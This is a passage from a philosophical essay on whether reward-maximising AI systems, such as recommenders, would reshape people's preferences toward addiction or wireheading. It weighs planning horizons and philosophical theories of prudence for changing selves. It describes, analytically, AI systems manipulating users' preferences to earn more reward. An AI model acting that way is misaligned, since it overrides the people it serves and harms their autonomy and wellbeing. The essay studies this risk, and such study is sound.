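The theorem covers only cases with two reward functions, finitely many states and deterministic actions, where the person can never return to θ₁. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover Bob, who goes back to his old preferences when the AI leaves him alone.

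But Bob's case doesn't need that help, and it can still hold if the AI's influence doesn't always last. Suppose that at each step the converted Bob has a probability *p* of slipping back even though the AI keeps working on him, and that the AI then has to convert him again at −100. The long-run average from constant influence is 100(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*) per step. This exceeds the 10 he gives for being left alone as long as *p* is below about 82%, so an AI could do better by influencing Bob even if he usually recovers at the next step.

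### Shorter and longer horizons

If influencing people earns more reward only in the long run, designers might build an AI that looks just a few steps ahead. An AI that always looked two steps ahead would leave Bob alone forever, because each time it planned, doing nothing would earn 20 and converting him would earn 0. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes longer to carry out, such as slowly teaching someone a new outlook.

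Clickbait shows the weakness of this approach. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher score immediately, but it disillusions the user, who then gives lower scores to whatever comes next. A recommender that optimises only one step ahead always serves clickbait to a user who still trusts it. One with a longer horizon serves news, because it accounts for the loss of trust. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

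Lengthening a recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait can lead to something worse. In a hypothetical example from Carroll and colleagues, the longer horizon gives the system enough time to learn that it can make users addicted. They treat whether real recommenders find such strategies as an open empirical question.

Some influence is optimal only at intermediate horizons. In another of their examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, falling by 1 at each later step. At a horizon of five steps, influence totals 4 and inaction 5. At six, influence totals 10 and inaction 6. Influence remains better up to fifteen steps, and inaction is better from sixteen onwards. The rewards from influence fade much as a drug's effects do when tolerance builds up, so an AI with a very long horizon might reject a crude form of stimulation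 that an AI with a shorter horizon would choose. They also construct a case where influence is best at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one, though they don't expect to meet it in practice.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimising. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it picked the one it predicted would lead to the longest viewing session. When engineers repeatedly deploy such a system, record what happens and retrain it, each round improves its estimate of the long-run result and, in turn, its choices. Carroll and colleagues show that with accurate enough estimates, this process ends up at the same strategy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. Real platforms fall short of that ideal because the estimates are poor, users and content keep changing, and other software reorders the recommendations for variety.

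### Applying the model to wireheading

Carroll and colleagues don't discuss wireheading, but a small change to Bob's example would cover it. In his second cognitive state, Bob would approve of spending his life in a simulation or with an electrode in his brain. His original self would score each step towards that life at −100, and his later self would score each step of living it at +100.

The comparison with doing nothing is then too weak. A capable AI could also improve Bob's ordinary life, and Theorem 1 allows for this, because its second term is the best result possible without changing him. Suppose the AI can give Bob an ordinary life worth *r* per step, and that bringing him round takes *m* steps. Wireheading wins when

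100(*H* − *m*) − 100*m* > *rH*, which simplifies to *H* > 200*m*/(100 − *r*)

| Best ordinary life (*r*) | Shortest horizon at which wireheading wins, if *m* = 1 | The same, if *m* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 223 |
| 40 | 4 | 334 |
| 90 | 21 | 2,001 |
| 99 | 201 | 20,001 |
| 100 | never | never |

If a step is a day, an AI that needed 100 days to win Bob over, and could otherwise give him a life that scored 90, would have to plan five and a half years ahead for wireheading to score higher. If that life scored 99, the AI would have to plan about 55 years ahead, by which time many people would be dead. The result therefore depends on premise 2, since the theorem assumes, without proving, that a wireheaded life scores higher than the best ordinary one.

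How large *m* would be depends on how firmly people hold the preferences that make them object. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that preferences change with age, hunger, the wording of a question and the act of choosing. Someone who picks one of two options tends to like it better afterwards and to think less of the other. But this happens mostly when the person's preference was weak or uncertain, and the most abstract values, such as security and benevolence, are fairly persistent. Many people probably refuse a wireheaded life because of convictions closer to these persistent values, so an AI limited to recommendations could not realistically convert them in one step. An AI that could operate on brains might be able to.

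The model also gives less support to the convergence claim than it first seems to. It predicts that an AI maximising real-time reward will move people towards preferences that it can satisfy more fully. The model has only two cognitive states, so the second is easily labelled "wireheading", but real people could come to want a great many things. The AI might make them love gardening, for example. It would favour wants that take few resources to satisfy and don't conflict with other people's, which rules out fame and perhaps any gardening that needs a lot of land. Wanting to lie quietly on the ground, like the people in Muehlhauser and Helm's example, meets both conditions well. If the AI could get people to want exactly that, it would not need electrodes or simulations.

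### Can scores before and after a change be added together?

All these totals add the original Bob's scores to the changed Bob's, and many economists and philosophers doubt that such sums mean anything. Each version's units are arbitrary, because he would still prefer the same actions if all his scores were multiplied by ten. Neither version's choices show which units are right, but the units affect the total. If the changed Bob gave +10 and −10 instead of +100 and −100, he would want the same things as before, but constant influence would earn 10*H* − 110, which at every horizon is less than the 10*H* from leaving him alone.

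Carroll and colleagues give an example where the sum goes against everybody's wishes.

| | AI does nothing | AI influences |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | 5 | 0 |
| Changed preferences | 25 | 20 |

Both versions of this person want the AI to do nothing, which would score 50 over ten steps. If the AI instead influences the person for nine steps and stops at the tenth, it scores 0 on the first step, 20 on each of the next eight and 25 on the last, for a total of 185. An AI that maximises the total therefore overrides what both versions want, because one of them scores outcomes with larger numbers.

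Someone who trusts the scores could reply that the changed person is better off, since even the action they dislike gives them a score of 20. Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect a person's wishes when their different selves agree. Their case is persuasive if the scores represent preferences, but less so if they accurately measure felt pleasure, because a hedonist could then say that both selves are mistaken about what is good for them.

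The objection seriously weakens the claim that influencing Bob is *best* for him, but it has much less force against the prediction that an AI would influence him, because a maximiser can add up numbers whether or not the sum is meaningful. Designers often supply a common scale without thinking about it. For example, a recommender that maximises viewing time counts a minute watched by a bored user the same as a minute watched by an obsessed one.

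Designers could try to correct for this by rescaling each version's scores to run from 0, for the worst available action, to 1, for the best. The original Bob then gives 1 to being left alone and 0 to influence, and the changed Bob does the reverse. Leaving him alone for *H* steps earns *H* and constant influence earns *H* − 1, so leaving him alone scores higher at any horizon. However, this rule counts anyone who gets the best available option as fully satisfied, even if all the options are miserable, so an AI scored this way would have little reason to improve anyone's life.

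Suppose the scale runs instead from the worst life a person can imagine to the best. The AI can now raise scores by improving lives, but also by lowering people's ambitions. If the novelist's best attainable life scores 0.7, but she would rate her life at 0.95 once wireheaded, the AI scores higher by wireheading her whenever the horizon is four steps or more, even if the first step scores 0.

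## Whose preferences count when a person changes

An AI that wireheads the novelist turns a woman who would have hated the idea into one who is glad of it. Philosophers discuss whether her earlier or later preferences should decide as a question of prudence, meaning rationality about one's own good. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) argues that whether someone lived prudently depends on their own concept of the good. He then runs into the problem that people's concepts of the good change throughout their lives.

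Suppose the novelist has 40 years left. By her present values, a year of ordinary life is worth +3 and a year of wireheading −10. If the AI wireheads her, she will value each wireheaded year at +10. For simplicity, assume that the change happens at once and lasts, that her values stay the same if she refuses, and that all the scores are on the same scale. The previous section gave reasons to doubt the last assumption.

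| | 40 years of ordinary life | 40 years of wireheading |
|---|---|---|
| By her present values | +120 | −400 |
| By her values once wireheaded | not needed | +400 |

### Counting every time equally

Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that when a good occurs makes no difference to how much it matters, so nobody should prefer a smaller good now to a greater one later. Thomas Nagel reached a similar view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), arguing that someone who sees the present as one time among many in their life must accept that reasons they will have later already bear on what they do now. A woman who will want a pension at 70 has a reason to save at 30, even if she feels no desire to.

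The simplest way to apply this to the novelist is to score each year by the values she has in that year. Wireheading then scores 400 to 120, and it would still score higher if she came to value it at only +4 a year. Her present horror is not counted, because she will not feel it in any of the wireheaded years.

*Nagel's Internalism* challenges the inference that being the same person means having the same interests. People change their minds about important things without becoming someone else, so the novelist can accept that she would be the wireheaded woman and still deny that she already has that woman's interests.

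Another objection comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011) describes a case like one of Parfit's. You wake in hospital, unable to remember whether you had a painful four-hour operation yesterday or will have a painful two-hour one tomorrow. Most people hope they had the longer operation, because it would be over, but this preference is a mistake if all times count equally.

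Dougherty replies that this bias can leave people worse off. Suppose a patient doesn't know whether she will have four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or just three hours on Thursday. A pill on Monday would shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes on the first schedule and lengthen it by 31 on the second. A pill on Wednesday would lengthen it by 30 minutes on the first schedule and shorten it by 30 on the second. If she dislikes risk and cares less about past pain, she will take both pills and suffer an extra minute on either schedule. Dougherty regards this as a puzzle, since disliking risk and wanting pain to be over both seem reasonable. His argument gives some support to treating pain equally at all times, but it concerns the timing of pain, while the novelist's problem is a change in values.

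### Past desires and future ideals

Parfit's main target was the Self-interest Theory, the view that each person should make their own life go as well as possible. *Parfit's P* quotes his remark that most people had believed it for over two millennia. In one version, a rational person gives equal weight to all their present and future desires. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks why this version leaves out past desires.

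Parfit imagines that he has wanted for fifty years to help save Venice, and has paid regularly into a fund. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. If it makes no difference when a person has a desire, his fifty years of wanting to save Venice could outweigh his desires in the few years he has left. He would then be irrational to stop paying, even though he will never want to pay again. A Self-interest Theorist who says that Parfit can ignore the old desire because it is past has admitted that the timing of a desire matters.

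Some desires no longer need satisfying once you lose them. If you want to swim when the moon rises, you probably want to only if you still feel like swimming then. Other desires aren't conditional in this way. Parfit describes meeting a stranger on a train and strongly wanting her to succeed in life, while knowing that this desire won't last. The novelist's objection could be of either kind. If she refuses because she expects to be bored, her objection no longer applies once she isn't bored. If she thinks a life without readers or friends would be a waste, she probably means it would be a waste even if she stopped thinking so.

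An objection of the second kind can win if past years count. Suppose she has held it for *t* years, and that each of those years has as much say over her future as each of the 40 to come. The average score for a year of wireheading is

(−10*t* + 10·40) / (*t* + 40)

The score for wireheading falls below 3, the score for ordinary life, when *t*, the number of years of objection, passes about 21.5. A woman who had objected for ten years should therefore accept wireheading, and one who had objected for 22 years should refuse. But if an AI could keep her alive and content for 400 years, those years would outweigh anything less than about 215 years of objection.

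The Self-interest Theorist might reply that people can ignore desires they gave up because they changed their minds about what is worth wanting. Parfit finds this plausible, but thinks it also applies to future desires. He uses Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he gave those later values equal weight, he might have to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass him in middle age. Parfit thinks nobody can rationally give the same weight to what they believe is justified and what they believe is worthless. Nagel was less strict, and allowed that the young man might instead treat both sets of values as mere preferences and make sure he could still become respectable later.

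Parfit compares values with beliefs. You can't honestly say that something is true but that you don't believe it, though you can say that it is true and that you may later stop believing it. Expecting to grow wiser doesn't strengthen the later self's claim either. If the young man knows what he will come to think, and expects it to be better justified, he has in effect changed his mind already. Some changes are also for the worse, and Parfit remarks that many poets choose worse poems for each new edition of their selected works.

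### Counting only present values

Parfit's alternative is the Present-aim Theory, on which what someone has reason to do depends on what they care about at the time. He starts from the Self-interest Theorists' own belief that a rational person may ignore other people's desires. Parfit asks why, if it matters *whose* a desire is, it shouldn't also matter *when* the person has it. A Present-aim theorist can then add, "I can rationally now ignore desires that are not mine now." Parfit favours a critical version of the theory, which allows that some desires are irrational however strongly a person holds them.

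The novelist refuses because, by her present values, wireheading scores −400 and refusing scores +120. Raising the score her later self would give wireheading from +10 to +1,000 a year makes no difference. She would accept only if she already thought wireheading was worth more than +3 a year. The case for ignoring her later preferences is strongest when she refuses because of an ideal. If she merely dislikes the idea, as she might dislike olives, Parfit's comparison with beliefs doesn't explain why she should ignore a later change of taste.

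A serious weakness of the theory is that present desires can be short-sighted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes people who prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one, but switch when the smaller one is close. Someone may sincerely plan to save for retirement, then spend the money each time a payment is due. If only present desires count, the novelist's refusal holds only until her resolve weakens, and an AI seeking her consent could wait for that moment. The critical version of the theory might exclude such lapses, but someone would have to decide which desires were lapses.

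It may also seem arrogant to assume that one's present values are the right ones. Parfit takes this worry seriously, but says that it extends to other people's values as well as to those of one's future self. If the novelist can't assume that her values are right because they are *present*, she also can't assume that they are right because they are *hers*, and she should give equal weight to the values of everyone who seems as likely to be right. Her wireheaded self would then be only one of billions of people whose values she has to weigh.

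### The young Russian nobleman

Parfit's best-known case of someone trying to constrain their future self is a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but fears that he will lose his ideals. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." In middle age he asks her to revoke the document, and she refuses.

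Someone who receives a promise can normally release the other person from it. Parfit thinks the middle-aged husband can't, because in an important sense he isn't the man his wife made the promise to. Psychological connectedness is what matters on this view. It is the overlap of memories, character and aims between a person at one time and at another, and it comes in degrees.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this argument would also undermine the promise itself. If the older man is too separate from his younger self to release his wife, the younger man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. The wife has also changed over twenty years, so perhaps the promise no longer binds her. And if losing his ideals amounts to the husband's death, she is now a widow, and the document requires the consent of a wife. Beck adds that the husband keeps many of his memories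 and traits, so he presumably keeps some right to release her.

The novelist could ask her AI for a similar promise never to wirehead her, even if she later begs for it. Beck's objection would be a problem once she had changed and was begging, because a woman who no longer existed would be deciding how another woman lived. It has much less force beforehand, when there is no wireheaded woman to wrong. The reason to refuse is also stronger than in the Russian's case, because his ideals fade by themselves, whereas the AI would be causing her change. The AI would be more like a wife who spent years talking her husband out of socialism and then said she was only respecting his wishes.

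If wireheading left very little connection between the two women, the +400 would hardly benefit the novelist, because from her point of view the AI would be ending her life and starting someone else's.

### Letting each self judge only its own life

In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist asks how to compare two lives when each would give the person different preferences. His example is someone who will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they stay single. He answers that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to how good that life is.

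Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, shows that two attractive principles can conflict. One is that a life is good for someone if they would favour it while living it. The other is that if they would prefer life A to life B whichever they led, then A is better for them. He asks us to imagine these attitudes:

| | Towards life A | Towards life B |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes of the person living A | 0 | −2 |
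| Attitudes of the person living B | +8 | +6 |

Both selves prefer A. But the person would be indifferent to A while living it and would favour B while living that, so only B is good for them. Bykvist gives up the second principle. He compares the 0 in the top left with the +6 in the bottom right and concludes that B is better. He therefore disagrees with Carroll and colleagues, who think an AI should respect a person's wishes when all their selves agree.

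An example in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) supports comparing lives in this way. One pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes you hate the sorbet and hate the ice cream slightly less. You can have the first pill with sorbet or the second with ice cream. Whichever you choose, you will prefer the ice cream to the sorbet, but it is obviously better to love the dessert you get than to hate it.

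For the novelist, Bykvist's comparison is between +3 for ordinary life and +10 for wireheading, so wireheading is the better life. The −10 doesn't count, because it is her opinion of a life she isn't leading. In another of his examples, which is even closer to wireheading, someone would rate two lives at −20 each if they led the first and at +20 each if they led the second. Bykvist thinks the second life is clearly better, though the person would be indifferent between the two whichever they led.

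However, he built his model for simpler cases. He assumes that people keep the same attitudes throughout life, and that their preferences are rational, autonomous and authentic. Preferences that an AI installed might not have all three qualities. He also says he hasn't dealt with conflicts between a person's earlier and later preferences, or with the creation of new ones, both of which occur in the novelist's case.

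His theory is also about which life is *good* for someone, while the Present-aim Theory is about what they have *reason* to choose, so one can accept both. The wireheaded life might be better for the novelist even though she has no present reason to choose it.

### Pettigrew's weighted selves

Richard Pettigrew began thinking about this problem when he couldn't decide whether to adopt a child. He knew that parenthood might change what he valued, and that his new values would probably suit a parent's life better than his current ones. His solution is to treat a person as a corporation whose members are their past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive and decides on behalf of them all, using a weighted average of their utilities.

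One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values conformity only a little more than independence, so conservation suits her better. But studies of police recruits suggest that the training would change her values until police work suited her very well. Let *m* be the value of the new life by her present values, *n* the value of the life that leaves her unchanged, and *k* the value of the new life by her later values. She should choose the new life if the weight she gives to her later self is greater than

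(*n* − *m*) / (*k* − *m*)

For the novelist, *m* is −10, *n* is 3 and *k* is 10, so the threshold is 13/20, or 65%. If she gives her later self half the weight, a year of wireheading averages 0 and she refuses. At 80%, it averages +6 and she accepts. If the AI could raise her ordinary life to +8 a year, the threshold would be 90%, and at +10 no weight would make her accept. A stronger objection to wireheading also raises the threshold. If she now rated it at −100, with her ordinary life still at +3, the threshold would be about 94%.

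But an AI could also lower the threshold by making her later self more enthusiastic.

| Later value of a wireheaded year | Weight needed on the later self |
|---|---|
| +4 | 93% |
| +10 | 65% |
| +30 | 33% |
| +100 | 12% |
| +1,000 | 1.3% |

Pettigrew anticipates this with the example of Fernando, who wants to commit part of his pension to charity but knows he will regret it when he retires. Fernando shouldn't abandon the plan just because his later self would feel more strongly. So Pettigrew suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values, and says this balances the later self's stronger feelings.

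Whether the larger gap and the lower weight balance depends on how fast the weight falls. The novelist should accept wireheading when the weight multiplied by the gap between her present and later scores is more than 13. The gap is now 20, so a weight of 0.5 gives 10 and she should refuse. If quadrupling the gap to 80 cuts the weight to a quarter, the product is still 10. If it only halves the weight, the product is 20 and she should accept. Pettigrew doesn't give a formula for the weights, so his theory alone doesn't rule out this kind of manipulation.

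Pettigrew also rejects a rule that all selves must have equal weight, because it often recommends changing your values to fit the world. Under that rule, someone in an oppressive society could do better by learning to value the oppression than by reducing it, if their values changed enough. Pettigrew finds that intolerable. Even in harmless cases, he thinks people who drop their values so easily seem to have sold out. Chris Heathwood disagrees, at least about prudence. His *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change* (2024) argues, against the philosopher Dale Dorsey, that adjusting your desires to suit the world is no less reasonable than changing the world to suit your desires. Since this claim is only about prudence, making peace with oppression could still be morally wrong.

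Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few limits on the weights, but he offers considerations that people might use to set them, such as gratitude. He imagines Blandine, who spent years training as a musician and whose interest has suddenly shifted to particle physics. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to practise and study, and she got her university place partly because of their work, so she may reasonably give their wishes some weight. The same reasoning could apply to the novelist, who spent years learning to write.

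The answer can depend on how finely someone describes the options. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting her scores 1. When he treats Sophie being an introvert and Sophie being an extrovert as separate possibilities, adopting her scores 0, although neither his beliefs nor his weights have changed. He responds to this technical problem by saying that the description should include everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about. That would be hard for designers whose AI can give people wants that nobody has had before.

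### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

All these calculations assume that the novelist knows what wireheading would be worth to her. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) questions this assumption. Some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way, as tasting a new fruit does. Paul calls others personally transformative, which *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) explains as changing a person's values. Becoming a parent can do both, and so would becoming a vampire, Paul's most famous example.

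Paul argues that a rational choice requires some idea of how valuable each outcome would be. When that value depends on what an experience is like, and only people who have had the experience know what it is like, nobody else can assign the value. The novelist therefore can't justify either the −10 or the +10 by imagining how wireheading would feel. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Choosing wireheading out of curiosity would be very risky, since the novelist may never want to come back.

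One reply is to treat the unknown value as an ordinary uncertainty. If the novelist thinks wireheading would be worth either +10 or 0 a year, and counts only how she would feel at the time, wireheading beats ordinary life once she thinks the chance of +10 is above 30%. She could estimate that chance by asking people who have tried it. Paul objects that she would be deferring to other people's values in one of the most personal decisions of her life. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that sparse statistics don't give people the knowledge they need to decide. Pettigrew agrees that sparse statistics aren't enough, but thinks people can form justified estimates from statistical evidence if they handle it carefully.

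The novelist may also have reasons to refuse that don't depend on how wireheading feels, such as not wanting to be cut off from her friends. Paul's argument is therefore strongest against refusals based on a guess about what the life would be like. It is weaker against an AI's prediction of her reaction, which might be accurate if the AI had watched thousands of people go through the change. But if she accepted because of that prediction, she would be relying on the AI's word.

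### Satisfying preferences and creating them

Suppose an AI gives the novelist a new desire every morning to hold a red pebble, then hands her one. If her life goes better with every desire she satisfies, the AI has improved it. Parfit distinguishes this version of the desire theory from one that counts only global desires, meaning desires about a whole life or a large part of one. The novelist could easily have a global desire for a life with fewer satisfied desires and no pebbles. However, the AI could probably also give her a global desire for a life of pebbles.

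Bykvist rules out some of these easy gains. Most people want not to have a headache, but they feel neutral about not having one and bad about having one. If satisfying such a want made a life better, people could improve their lives by creating more wants like it. He therefore counts something as good for a person only if they have a positive attitude towards it. This excludes the pebble if the novelist would merely be upset without it, but not if it delights her. Wireheading could produce real delight, so it could also meet this condition.

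A stricter rule would count only preferences that will exist anyway, because wanting people's preferences to be satisfied doesn't by itself give a reason to create more preferences. Nagel's young man will come to want security whether or not anyone interferes, so an adviser can reasonably plan for that. The wireheaded woman's desires will exist only if the AI creates them. Excluding the +400 they contribute leaves only the present comparison of −400 with +120, so even someone who counts every year equally should refuse.

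This rule seems right for pebbles but less so for education. Parents who pay for piano lessons may create a love of music that their child would not otherwise have had, and most people would count that love as a benefit. Applying the rule also requires predicting what people would have wanted without the AI, which is the baseline problem from the previous section. And the rule protects people only before their desires change, because once the novelist's new desires exist, satisfying them is no longer a way of creating them.

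One compromise gives no credit for creating and satisfying a desire, but subtracts points for creating one and leaving it unsatisfied. The wireheaded years then score 0 at best, compared with 120 for ordinary life. But if her ordinary life were worth −1 a year, it would total −40 over the same 40 years, and wireheading would score higher unless her present objection also counted. The compromise therefore gives people whose lives are already bad the least protection against being wireheaded.

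### What this means for premise 3

Premise 3 combines the prediction that the changed person will approve with the claim that their present objection won't stop the AI. The philosophical views mostly don't dispute the prediction, but they differ over whether the approval gives anyone a reason to make the change.

| What counts | Would it give an AI a reason to create the later self? | Can the present self block it? |
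|---|---|---|
| Present and future years equally | Yes | No |
| Past years as well | Yes, if she has objected for less than about 21.5 years | Only with a long-standing objection |
| Present values only | No | Yes, until the change |
| Each self's view of its own life | Yes, if created preferences count | No |
| Pettigrew's weighted average | Only if the later self's weight is above 65% | Yes, if she sets the weights |
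| Only preferences that will exist anyway | No | Yes, until the change |

Real-time reward belongs in the top row because it scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. An AI with that objective fits premise 3 well. An AI that scored the whole future by the novelist's values at the time of the decision would not fit it, because it would gain nothing from changing her values.

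Even the views that favour wireheading are theories of what would be prudent for the person being wireheaded. Many prudent choices are still that person's to make, and someone who forced a friend into a better career would wrong the friend. Pettigrew (2021) remarks in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy. In his own theory, the present self decides how much weight to give past, present and future preferences, so an AI that set those weights would be taking over the present self's role.

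A veto for present values can also prevent an unwanted change from being reversed. Suppose an AI consults the novelist's present values each day. It will never decide to wirehead her, because she objects on every day before the change. But if she changes by accident, or somebody else wireheads her, the AI will find that her present values favour staying as she is. The veto would then block anyone's attempt to restore her earlier values.

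## Whether refusal before the change or approval after it should decide

The novelist refuses wireheading before the AI changes her and is glad of it afterwards. The theories in the previous section set how much weight each judgment should get, but either judgment could be unreliable, because her refusal may be mostly a dislike of change and her approval may be mostly an effect of the procedure.

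### Nozick's experience machine

Philosophers usually defend refusal with Nozick's experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version. The machine can give you any experience you want, such as writing a great poem or being loved. Once inside, you forget that you chose it, so everything seems real. Friendly aliens run the machines and offer them to everyone, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would enter for the rest of your life.

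Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. In the original passage, *The Experience Machine* (1974), he explains that people want to do things, not only to feel as though they are doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has spent years floating in a tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. He adds that the machine would confine people to a man-made reality.

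Nozick was arguing against the view that only experiences matter, which includes hedonism. The refusals don't refute this view directly, since most people could be wrong about what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more modest argument as more convincing. According to this argument, the best explanation for why so many people care about reality for its own sake is that contact with reality really is good for them. The argument fails if something else explains the refusals better.

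### Experiments on refusal

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked 79 first-year students Nozick's 1974 question, and 84% refused. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a worry that the machine would break down, so they weren't refusing the life that Nozick described.

In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking whether people already in an experience machine would leave it. Ross (2022), in *A Response to The Experience Machine*, quotes his story in full. A man in sunglasses rings your doorbell and tells you that scientists plugged your brain into an experience machine by mistake. You can stay, and forget the conversation, or "go back to your real life". De Brigard gave versions of the story to small groups of students. The Chronicle of Higher Education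 reports the results in the first three rows below, and Ross reports those in the last.

| What students learned about their real life | Share who chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| It is "not at all like" the life they know | 41% |

De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things already are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, gives an everyday example. Researchers offered two groups of electricity customers the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred the combination labelled as their current service, and only 6% preferred the other group's.

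A rough calculation shows how far this bias could explain the refusals. If people cared only about keeping their present life, the share who would stay in the machine should match the 84% who refuse to enter it, and 16% would choose reality. If they cared only about reality, 84% would choose it. In the version with no details about real life, 54% did, which is slightly nearer to the second figure. The comparison isn't exact, because De Brigard never asked his own students Nozick's original question, and each of his groups had only 24 people.

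In his story, anyone who leaves the machine also loses everybody they know, as the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out, so some students may have stayed because they loved those people. When Smith asked a more varied group from two countries, and stressed that leaving meant starting their lives again, 71% chose to stay.

Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether with a story about a stranger called Boris, which Rowland (2017) reprints in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently. Weijers asked 82 students what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effect on anyone else, and 54.5% chose the machine.

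That is about 40 percentage points more than the 16% who would enter Nozick's machine themselves, but most of the increase didn't come from changing the status quo. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 points to clearing up distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to their own lives, so attachment to the status quo could account for between 12 and 24 of the 40 points.

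Boris's two lives also differ in how enjoyable they are. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people recruited online chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he gave participants no way to answer that the lives were equally good. But he asked them to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Rowland concludes that many people value both reality and pleasure but give more weight to pleasure, so a large enough gain in pleasure can outweigh the loss of reality. This fits De Brigard's results, since far fewer students chose reality when it was a prison.

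Other people matter at least as much as familiarity. In 2018 Weijers asked 140 American adults to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine with improved versions of their favourite people, and 42% thought they should accept. He asked another 101 to imagine that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again, and 68% of them thought they should accept. Weijers (2019) concludes that many people think of home as wherever their loved ones live.

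In his earlier paper he had called it irrational to prefer real relatives to copies that would feel the same. That assumes only the feeling matters, which Nozick denied. A woman who refuses to leave her daughter for a perfect imitation is attached to her present life, but she isn't making a mistake about probabilities or prices.

These experiments concern illusions, and people seem to object less to pleasure without illusion. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill makes people feel wonderful but doesn't change what they see and hear, so it is closer to an electrode than to a simulation.

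Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, notes that hedonists have used such results to argue that there is no widespread intuition against their view. The results make a bare refusal weaker evidence than philosophers once thought, but they also make approval afterwards weaker evidence. About half of De Brigard's students wanted to stay in a machine after merely imagining that they already lived in one. A wireheaded woman would have the same bias in favour of the life she was leading, even if the AI had not changed her values.

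### The argument from later approval

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill proposed that one pleasure is better than another if all or nearly all people who have experienced both prefer it. The wireheaded woman seems qualified to judge by this test, because she has lived both as a novelist and as a wirehead. When she refused, she had lived only as a novelist, so she was rejecting a pleasure she had never experienced.

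Her approval would be good evidence if she might have withheld it. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that moving to a new city would be good for her. If 90% of people who suit the city are glad after a year, and 20% of people who don't suit it are glad, then her being glad raises the chance to 66%. Suppose instead that wireheading makes 99% of people approve if the life is good for them and 95% approve if it isn't. Her approval then raises the chance that the life is good for her from 30% to only 31%.

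All values have causes, so it isn't enough to object that the AI caused her approval. Perhaps a teacher caused her love of novels. The problem with her approval is that she would have given it almost regardless of what the wireheaded life was like. A hedonist can reply that her pleasure makes her life good, rather than being evidence that it is good. That is consistent, but it makes her approval irrelevant, and the hedonist should recommend the same life to someone who would enjoy it but disapprove of it.

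Mill's test also needs a judge who can still appreciate both options. The wireheaded woman may remember every day she spent writing but no longer see why she bothered. Mill thought that people who give themselves up to lower pleasures have often already lost the capacity for higher ones, and he didn't count them as judges. The novelist isn't a full judge either, because she has never felt what the wirehead feels. The best judge would be someone like Boris, who has gone back and forth, if each return restored the values that went with that life.

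The most serious problem with appealing to later approval is that it supports any change that also makes the person approve of it. An AI could make the novelist adore wireheading, or counting pebbles, and she would be grateful in both cases. If it wireheaded her and then restored her old values, she would be grateful for that too, because she would again be horrified by how she had been living. If later approval justified a change, it would justify both wireheading her and undoing it. Later approval can still be useful as a minimum requirement, because there is very little to be said for a change that people regret even afterwards.

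### What could make a change legitimate

Since both judgments are unreliable, several writers look at how the change happens. The political theorist Jon Elster took the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called such preferences adaptive, because they adjust, without the person noticing, to what the person can get. He contrasted them with deliberate attempts to change one's own wants, such as a Stoic's efforts to want less.

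Elster also suggested a safeguard. If someone knows they are free to do a thing and free not to do it, necessity can't be what made them want to do it. A woman who loves her simulated life because the AI has closed off every alternative is in the fox's position, and giving her alternatives would show whether she really prefers it. But the safeguard doesn't cover manipulation, which Elster treated as a separate problem, because the AI could leave the alternatives available and remove her desire for them.

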